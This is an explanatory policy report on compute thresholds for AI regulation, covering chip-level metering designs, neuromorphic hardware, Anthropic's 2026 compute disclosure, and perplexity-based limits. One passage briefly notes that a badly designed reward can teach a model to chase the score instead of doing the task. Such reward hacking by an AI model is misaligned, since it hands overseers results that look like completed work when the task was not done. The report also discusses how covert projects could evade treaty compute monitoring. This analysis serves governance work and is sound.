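The method needs tensor cores, a counter that tracks them and a published maximum clock speed, and only Nvidia's GPUs offer that exact combination. It would also miss networks that do most of their computation outside the matrix units, as a network of additions or one-bit logic might. Ansari notes that Nvidia designed its counters for debugging, and considers them the weakest basis for metering where the owner has a motive to mislead. They suit domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate.

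### Metering built for the purpose

Ansari describes two sturdier designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Each circuit holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the owner must renew it. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other design puts a separate processor beside the accelerator, inside a tamper-detecting enclosure, where it can observe everything that passes in and out.

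The most detailed version of the second design is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), described in Petrie and Aarne (2025), *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. All data entering or leaving an accelerator would pass through an "interlock", a checkpoint that the extra processor controls. The accelerator's network card is a natural place for the interlock because another company can make a replacement card.

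The interlock could add up the operations of a training run spread over many chips. A simple running total can count the same operations twice, because chips constantly exchange results. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, A receives a message with a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, though the chips performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a list with a separate entry for every chip.

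1. The owner switches every chip off and on again, which clears its memory, and each interlock starts a new entry for its own chip at zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another, the interlock attaches its whole list.
3. The receiving interlock adds any chips it has not seen and, where both lists have an entry for the same chip, keeps the higher number.

The table follows the example one step further, with A doing another 500 operations at the end.

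| Event | A's list | B's list | Total on A's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A 2,000 | B 0 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result; B performs 1,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A 2,500, B 1,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | 3,500 |

B's list is now out of date, but it still includes everything that could have influenced the data B holds. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a list for a million chips is about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators send each other. Data from outside the cluster could come from earlier computation, so the interlock would record a digital fingerprint of it. An auditor would then have to vouch for the data, or the system would delay it.

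FlexHEG's total doesn't quite match the one in EU law, which also counts the computation used to generate texts that the developer considers and rejects. FlexHEG would miss this computation on any chip whose texts the developer threw away, because that chip never sent anything on. It would also count safety tests, which the Commission excludes, if they ran on the same chips before those chips sent their results.

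A larger gap is that the design assumes each interlock already has a count of the operations its chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from the chip's counters, the programs it runs or its power use. FlexHEG can add up the counts across chips, but how to obtain them on unfamiliar hardware remains unsolved.

Neither design is a finished product yet. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips carry the technology. If work had started when the survey came out in April 2026, metering would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for circuits built into the chip. Replacing a part on existing machines would be faster, and Scher and Thiergart think one such version could be ready for testing in under two years.

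### What is missing for neuromorphic chips

Ansari's survey leaves out neuromorphic hardware, and none of the methods above carries over without a change.

Different types of AI chip have no common set of counters. A counter of tensor-core activity is meaningless on a spiking chip such as Loihi 2. Petrie and Aarne would prefer signals that are the same on every type of accelerator, so that the system need not be redesigned for each one, but a spike count, a matrix-unit counter and the current in an analogue memory cell have no common unit. FlexHEG would also need a new way of sending its lists. A spike is a message of a few bytes, while the list for a machine with 1,152 chips, the size of Intel's Hala Point, would be 32 kilobytes. The interlocks could attach the list only occasionally, so the totals would lag behind the work.

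There is no settled figure for energy per operation. The Loihi 2 system that ran a small language model used about 100 times as much energy per token to write text as to read a long prompt, although the number of operations per token was almost the same. Analogue designs vary as widely. Abouagor (2026), in *FCDC*, models a memory cell that uses 0.94 femtojoules to multiply and add, compared with 119 for the design it is an alternative to (a femtojoule is a thousandth of a picojoule). The 0.94 figure comes from a simulation, and nobody has built the cell. Most of the energy in that design goes to the circuits that convert signals between analogue and digital form, so a wattmeter would mainly measure the converters' power use.

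The machines also lack a recognisable signature. China's Darwin Monkey draws only about as much power as three H100s, so nobody would find it by its electricity bill or its heat. Its power use would also vary with how often its neurons fire, which depends on the data it is processing, so a steady pattern is less likely.

No registry covers these chips. Scher and Thiergart would track "AI chips" from the factory onwards and, like American export controls, exclude other chips. That works if the definition of an AI chip includes every chip that matters. A definition by rated performance would leave out Loihi 2 and perhaps NorthPole.

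### Few makers and few chips

The missing registry is the easiest of these gaps to fill, because it requires only a serial number, an owner and a place for each chip, without defining an operation. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres in 2023, which makes it practical to record advanced chips as they leave the factory. This is less true of some neuromorphic designs, such as SpiNNaker2, which uses an older 22-nanometre process that more factories can supply. But the production runs are tiny. Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and the SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden together contain about 37,000 chips, all designed by a handful of companies and universities.

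Methods that treat the chip as a physical object also work on any design. Inspectors can count chips, and Ansari rates on-site inspection as ready for use. Scher and Thiergart argue that access to a site can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Another method checks a chip's location by timing its replies to a network of trusted servers, since no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. For this check, the chip needs a protected secret key to prove its identity, which Nvidia's H100 has and a research chip may not.

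These advantages may not last. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to become less concentrated between about 2032 and 2036, close to when purpose-built metering might become common. There is still time to prepare for neuromorphic hardware, because existing machines are far too small to matter for a training threshold. To perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 67,000 Loihi 2 chips at Intel's higher speed rating for Hala Point, or about 3.5 million at its lower one. Either order would be far larger than any a neuromorphic chipmaker is known to have filled, and the manufacturer would know about it long before training began.

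## Does training compute still track what AI systems can do?

Models trained with much more compute are still generally more capable, but training compute no longer reliably ranks the leading models. This is mainly because, since 2024, developers have made models much more capable with methods that need not add much to the operation count; hardware explains little of the change. As a result, some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below 10^26 operations, the threshold California and New York use to define a frontier model.

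### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company's Claude models take to train. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that moved the frontier of AI capability. The totals include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. Anthropic's post about slowing AI development, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gave the same figure that day, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes. The post adds that in many cases the models "used considerably less", a line quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

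McCandlish credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold might affect it more than most of them.

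That recommendation makes the disclosure more credible, because a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to point out that the threshold misses its own models. But Anthropic gave only an upper limit, without naming the models or saying how much compute any of them used, and the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter who estimates the size of AI models from prices and chip data, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with more training compute for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. If either of them crossed 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, even though most of its models are not frontier models.

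Anthropic did not give the number format either, and Nesov's estimates show how much it affects outside estimates of training compute. Nesov first guessed that the Claude Opus 4 series started from a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic on about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed 25,000 H100s working in 16 bits. Half as many chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations, about 7.5 × 10^25, which is under Anthropic's limit. The number format accounts for a factor of two in that fourfold correction. The same mistake would cause a larger error on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, since Nesov puts their 8-bit speed at 4.4 times their 16-bit speed, rather than the usual two.

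Nesov thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates models by how long the hardest programming tasks they can solve would take a person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If Nesov is right, a model that California's definition probably excludes held the best result on a prominent measure of capability. METR's estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

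Anthropic had stayed below the threshold before. In early 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a passage Simon Willison quotes on a software blog. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also said future models would be much bigger, but most of those it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

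### Why hardware and algorithms affect a fixed line differently

A simple formula separates the two effects:

E = A × h × M

M is the money a developer spends on chip time, and h is the number of operations each dollar buys. Training compute, the quantity used in legal thresholds, is h × M. A is algorithmic efficiency, the number of operations under an older training recipe that one operation is now worth. Multiplying training compute by A gives E, or "effective compute", the number of operations the older recipe would need to produce an equally capable model.

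Cheaper hardware lets more developers cross a fixed compute threshold, but it does not make their models more capable for the same number of operations. Better algorithms do, and the law does not account for them.

The table starts from Heim and Koessler's estimate that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. The 4-bit row uses the earlier example of a run 2.8 times as fast as a 16-bit one, and assumes that rounding wastes a quarter of the compute.

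| Change | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | What 10^25 FLOP is worth under the old recipe | Operations needed to match the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.0 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| A dollar buys twice as many operations | $3.5 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 4-bit training | $2.5 million | 0.75 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Algorithms become three times as efficient | $7.0 million | 3.0 × 10^25 | 0.33 × 10^25 |

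Better algorithms let a developer match an older model with a third of the operations, which puts the new model well below the threshold. Low-precision training makes a run cheaper but slightly raises the operation count for a given capability, so a threshold that counts all operations equally still applies to the model.

Other changes since 2024 also affect capability at a fixed count. The EU's rules treat each of them differently.

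| Source of change | Does the EU's 10^25 total include it? | Effect on a model with a fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or lower-precision hardware | The total counts operations, whatever they cost | None, or a small loss |
| Better algorithms | No | More capable |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Depends on how the developer divides the total |
| Distillation from a stronger model | In part; the stronger model's own training is left out | More capable |
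| Inference after release | No | More capable in use |

### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers express the benefit of a better training method as a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of three, one operation does what three did before. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 have a multiplier of about three. In Nesov's example, if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a developer with the new methods could match it with 10^26, which is exactly California's threshold, though matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more.

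Developers also differ in how efficiently they use compute. An online comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families of language models trained without help from stronger models. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no single algorithm in Gopher's paper that explained the gap. This is only one benchmark, and the models are old, but the European and Californian thresholds also differ by a factor of ten. A rule that treats equal operation counts as equal capability can be wrong by that much even for models from the same period.

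Algorithms may also be improving faster than before. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration, with less confidence, to AI systems that help with AI research. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

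If algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. If METR's factor of two applied to algorithms alone, efficiency would grow ninefold a year and the same drop would take just over one year. METR's full range gives 8 to 19 months. These times are rough because METR measured capability on a general index, which also reflects compute and data. They still suggest that if legislators review a threshold every few years, the compute needed for the same capability could fall tenfold between reviews.

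Compute still matters because developers need it to find better algorithms. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026). Much of that investment goes into research experiments, which the European Commission lets developers leave out of a model's compute total. A company's whole stock of chips may therefore predict its progress better than the operation count of its latest model.

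### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some methods improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model's weights for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

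With those numbers, the method would widen the gap between small and large developers. The larger run has 100,000 times as many operations as the smaller one but about 360,000 times as much effective compute. A university group that copied the method would gain almost nothing. Estimates of algorithmic progress based on the largest runs therefore overstate how much the same methods help developers far below a threshold.

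Assuming a fourfold gain at every scale overstates the benefit much less for a developer just below the threshold than for a much smaller one. If the benefit in Davidson's example grows by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, matching an ordinary 10^25 FLOP model takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, compared with 2.5 × 10^24 if the fourfold gain applied at every scale. Scale dependence therefore makes it harder for a small group with a thousandth of the compute to match a model at the threshold, but hardly hinders a well-funded company with a third of it.

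Davidson asks whether AI could keep improving its own software ever faster without more chips, and concludes that scale dependence slows this down, but probably only slightly. AI companies are likely to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so the compute in their runs changes little between measurements.

### Reinforcement learning and other later training

Until about 2024, the largest gains came from bigger pre-training runs. Each new GPT model used roughly a hundred times as much pre-training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 broke this trend, which would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Even so, on METR's measure, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person three hours, up from four minutes for GPT-4.

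The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates a rise of 6 points a year for models without this ability.

Kaplan compared three OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss, using Anthropic's internal version of the index. GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. At the slower rate of 6 points a year, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken more than three and a half years. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

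GPT-4.5 shows what pre-training alone could still do. It was a very large model with a lower loss than any of the three OpenAI models. It scored 137, ten points above GPT-4o but 12 below o3. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 was four points better overall, so the additional pre-training seems to have improved its broad ability but added little skill at coding, a commercially important task.

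These comparisons hold pre-training loss constant but not total compute, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. Both the European and the Californian totals include it. The comparisons do weaken Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training. Leaving out the later stages was reasonable in 2024, when they usually added about 1% to the total. If those stages now account for the difference between a score of 127 and one of 149, a pre-training count would rank GPT-4.5 above o3 and treat GPT-4o and o3 as about the same.

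A total that includes every stage has a different weakness, because an operation in reinforcement learning does not teach a model as much as one in pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. If a model writes a 10,000-token answer and the software then marks it right or wrong, that mark carries at most one bit of information. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of each token, so if each taught it even one bit, it would learn 10,000 bits from 10,000 tokens.

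Yet reinforcement learning produced large gains, presumably because the few bits it provides concern exactly the tasks that benchmarks measure. Two developers that use the same total compute can therefore produce quite different models, depending on how they divide it between reinforcement learning and the rest of training. The inefficiency of reinforcement learning also helps thresholds track capability, since a developer that wants to keep improving a model this way has to use more and more compute, all of which counts toward the total.

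OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a view closer to the older one. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes pre-training as the step that creates a model's abilities and reinforcement learning as a way of drawing them out. The best example is GPT-4, which could already reason usefully in steps before OpenAI built reasoning models. If Pachocki is right, pre-training compute limits what a model can eventually do, and a small model will gain less from later training than a large one. The scores of GPT-4o and o3 don't settle this, because they show how much ability OpenAI added after pre-training but not the limit on how much it could add.

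### Distillation from stronger models

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The EU does not count the compute used to train the better model toward the new model's total.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I learned this week* estimates that a trillion tokens from a frontier model would cost a developer about $25 million at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens. The author admits that a trillion is a guess at how many tokens the developer would need. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on those tokens takes six operations per active weight per token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per active weight per token. Nesov now guesses that the Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active weights, which would add 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU's threshold, not counting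 the new model's pre-training.

Under the European rule, if the Commission counts the compute used to generate text a developer buys, as it does for text the developer generates itself, the buyer has to know the size of the seller's model. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish this, so a buyer acting in good faith would have to guess.

Distillation is only one way followers save compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) uses the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save energy. Chinese developers also copy efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, train on the same reinforcement-learning tasks at lower cost, and pick up ideas from publications and, in some cases, from spies. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the US and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

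Drafting therefore gives a follower about seven months of progress. The compute in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so seven months of growth is a factor of 2.2. If algorithms also triple in efficiency each year, the factor is a little over four. On these assumptions, a follower could reach a leader's former level with between a quarter and a half of the operations it would otherwise need.

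Distillation is less of a problem for a threshold meant to give early warning than for one meant to control the spread of a capability. A developer cannot distil an ability that no existing model has. The first model with a dangerous new skill will usually come from a leading developer with a large training run, so regulators can test it and learn of the skill early. Other developers may then distil that skill into models that fall below the threshold, and a regulator who relied on compute alone would not test them.

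### Inference compute

A reasoning model can often answer a hard question better by using more computation, which the training total does not include. The same trained model can therefore be more or less capable depending on how much computation its user allows.

The effect of scaling up inference is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that developers scaled up inference, used more reinforcement learning and began releasing reasoning models within a few months of one another. The extra 8 points a year on its index since September 2024 is the combined effect of all three changes and anything else that happened in that period.

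Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on most of the measures it studied, but not on WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code. WeirdML allows five attempts and no external tools, which may explain the difference because models can't go through a long process of trial and error. Epoch AI also suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. Either explanation implies that part of the recent progress depends on the conditions in which people use a model, which total training compute doesn't measure.

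Most of the recent gains probably didn't come from spending ever more on inference for each task, though, as Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues. A comment on the article suggests comparing growth in the cost of running METR's tasks with growth in the tasks' length. If models go from three-hour to 12-hour tasks while the cost per task rises fourfold, the cost per hour of human work stays the same. If the cost rises sixteenfold, developers are buying much of the improvement with inference, and the trend will end when users stop paying for it.

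### Can compute still pick out the most advanced models?

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments overestimate how well they can predict a model's abilities from its training compute. Hooker wrote that the relationship was changing quickly because of better data, techniques applied after pre-training and small models that overtook much larger ones. California's expert report on frontier AI policy, which the governor commissioned after vetoing the 2024 bill, called compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost but recommended combining it with other measures.

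The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Hooker on individual models. GPT-4.5 used a very large pre-training run but scored below o3. Opus 4.6 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP but led METR's measure. A regulator who knew only that one model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and another took 2 × 10^26 could not say with much confidence which was more dangerous.

Heim, Erben and their co-authors make the narrower claim that a compute threshold can pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. This works only if the threshold is set at the right level, and neither of the two main thresholds is. The 10^26 FLOP threshold misses some of the most advanced models, as Anthropic has now said of its own models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold covers too many. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it within months.

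The 10^25 FLOP threshold still works as a filter. Anthropic expects it to cover more of its models than a threshold of 10^26, so some Claude models must fall between the two. If Anthropic is also right that its training is unusually efficient, competitors with equally capable models have probably used more compute and are above 10^25 as well. If, for example, 40 models exceeded the threshold, including the 15 most advanced, the authority would examine 25 models unnecessarily but miss none of the 15.

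That becomes less certain each year as algorithms improve, while cheaper hardware adds to the 25. Heim and Koessler cite a rate at which the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so their $7 million run of 2024 would cost about $3.5 million in 2026. In 8-bit arithmetic it would cost about half of that, which many start-ups could afford. To address this, Anthropic recommends applying the 10^25 threshold only to large developers, much as California and New York do with their revenue test. A small company that distils a frontier model would fall outside such a rule on both revenue and operation count.

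Both sides of this dispute also rely on weak data. AI companies usually keep their training totals secret, so studies of compute and capability use outside estimates. Nesov's first guess for the Opus 4 models was at least three times too high, and McCandlish says outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's totals. Among models whose training compute differs by less than a factor of ten, errors of this size can hide a relationship between compute and capability or create a false one.

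### What the disclosure means for treaties

backslashN considers Anthropic's figures very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, called Plan A, would let developers publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need fewer operations than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities need, and that a model at the level of Fable 5.0 might still take 10^26 operations with the newest methods.

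Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 23,400 H100s running at half their peak speed. The chips alone would draw about 16 megawatts. Eight-bit arithmetic would halve the number of chips, and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency would cut it further, to about 3,900 H100s drawing 2.7 megawatts. Together, these changes could let a cluster one sixth the size produce an equally capable model. Inspectors would notice the change in number format only if they knew what the chips were doing, and they might not notice the better algorithm at all.

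The strictest treaty proposal leaves a larger margin for algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute in Nesov's example. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year, a developer would need a little over four years to train such a model within the limit, or about two years if efficiency improved ninefold a year. A treaty would probably slow that progress, since algorithm research uses large amounts of compute.

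## What measures could supplement or replace compute thresholds?

No current proposal could replace a compute threshold on its own. Perplexity and capability tests measure what a model can do regardless of hardware, but regulators cannot apply them until the model is at least partly trained. The other proposals either still count operations or measure something other than capability.

### A line relative to the largest run

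A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26.

They also looked at a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The 165 models above the fixed threshold are a running total, not a yearly figure, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But the number of models crossing the fixed threshold grows each year, while the number of new models covered by the moving one stays about the same.

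This stability comes from the way developers divide their compute. Between 2017 and 2023, models of ten times the size received roughly ten times as much of all training compute. If that pattern holds, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is about

n ≈ ln(10) ÷ s ≈ 2.3 ÷ s

where s is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. A share of 15% gives 15 models. Total compute does not appear in the formula, so the number stays the same even if the world's computing grows fourfold a year. It would rise to 46 if so many companies trained at the top that the largest run took only 5%.

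Kumar and Manning fitted their forecast to 296 models from a database of notable models, all from before OpenAI's first reasoning models. They expect it to undercount, mostly among smaller models.

A relative threshold also depends on the size of the largest training run, which companies keep secret. If the largest run so far took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10^25. If a competitor then trained a model with 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and the rules would no longer cover most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which the company says used less than 10^26, even though the models were as capable as before. A smaller developer could not know whether the rules applied to it until its rivals disclosed their totals. An authority could reduce the problem by collecting totals in confidence and publishing the threshold once a year.

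Cheaper chips do not undermine a threshold set relative to the largest training run, because they raise all developers' compute totals together. But the comparison would be skewed if developers' compute were counted differently. If the largest run used floating-point numbers and a competitor trained in integers, the EU's definition of a floating-point operation could leave out most of the competitor's work.

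### Moving the fixed line

Governments could also keep a fixed threshold and change the number, but proposals differ on whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany wanted the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP raised, while Anthropic wants the threshold for large developers to be 10^25 instead of 10^26. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, describes the EU's figure as a product of 2023 technology and the dispute over it as a test of whether the AI Act can adapt without making the law unpredictable.

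One side wants the threshold to cover a constant number of models, which would require raising it about fourfold a year to keep up with the compute that developers use. The other wants it to mark a constant level of capability, which would require lowering it as algorithms improve, perhaps by a factor of three a year. After two years at those rates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become 1.6 × 10^26 under the first approach and 1.1 × 10^24 under the second, a 144-fold difference.

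Raising the threshold would also save less work than it seems. Under the forecast for 2028, going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would only halve the number of models covered. Limiting a 10^25 rule to large companies, as Anthropic recommends, would probably exempt more models, and auditors can check a company's revenue regardless of which chips it uses. But such a rule could miss a government laboratory, or a start-up that has raised billions and has little revenue.

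Changing the compute threshold doesn't settle what counts as an operation, so a developer using one-bit logic would have the same dispute with the Commission at 10^24 as at 10^26.

### How well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text token by token and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It scores well if it gives high probabilities to the tokens that come next. In this example, two models read the same four tokens.

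| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to token 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability given to token 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probability given to token 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Probability given to token 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Product of the four | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.15 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as pre-training loss, is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. The weaker model's perplexity was 3.2, so on average it was as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

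In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone for crossing a limit is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not name a first limit or a date. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which.

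The table lists the published figures beside scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" initiative. Microsoft's figure comes from a statement by its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
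|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Microsoft MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | – |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | – |

OpenAI does not state the base of its logarithm. If it is natural, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model at 0.76 to a choice among about 2.1.

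According to Cotra and Denain, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate but less than five months at the faster one, so companies that agreed on a limit would have little idea how long they had to prepare.

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, covering models from Claude 1 to its latest internal ones. Faisal reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data and units. In the post accompanying Anthropic's curve, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but lists drawbacks to using it as a limit.

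New hardware hardly affects perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester can compute it for a model trained in 16 bits, in 4 bits or by a method that can't be measured in FLOP. Researchers already use it to compare ternary models with full-precision ones. An analogue chip would give a slightly different score on each run, but testers could average the results. Perplexity also reflects better algorithms, because a model that learns more from each operation gets a lower score. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. But it applies only to models that predict text or something like it, so it would not rate a spiking network that steers a drone.

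### What perplexity leaves out

The most serious problem is that reinforcement learning barely changes the loss, as the figures for GPT-4o and o3 show. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

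*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's objection that a limit on pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the waiting time to find better training methods. Reinforcement learning carries its own risk, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. Anthropic has an interest in the argument because it sells models that depend heavily on reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's data support the claim that companies would put more effort into it.

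The choice of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, also changes the score. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte text is 250. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.0. If another cuts it into 200 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the log-perplexity is 1.25, although the model predicts the text equally well. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the length of the text. Both cases then give 0.36 (250 ÷ ln 2 ÷ 1,000). Mowshowitz mentions a related worry that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

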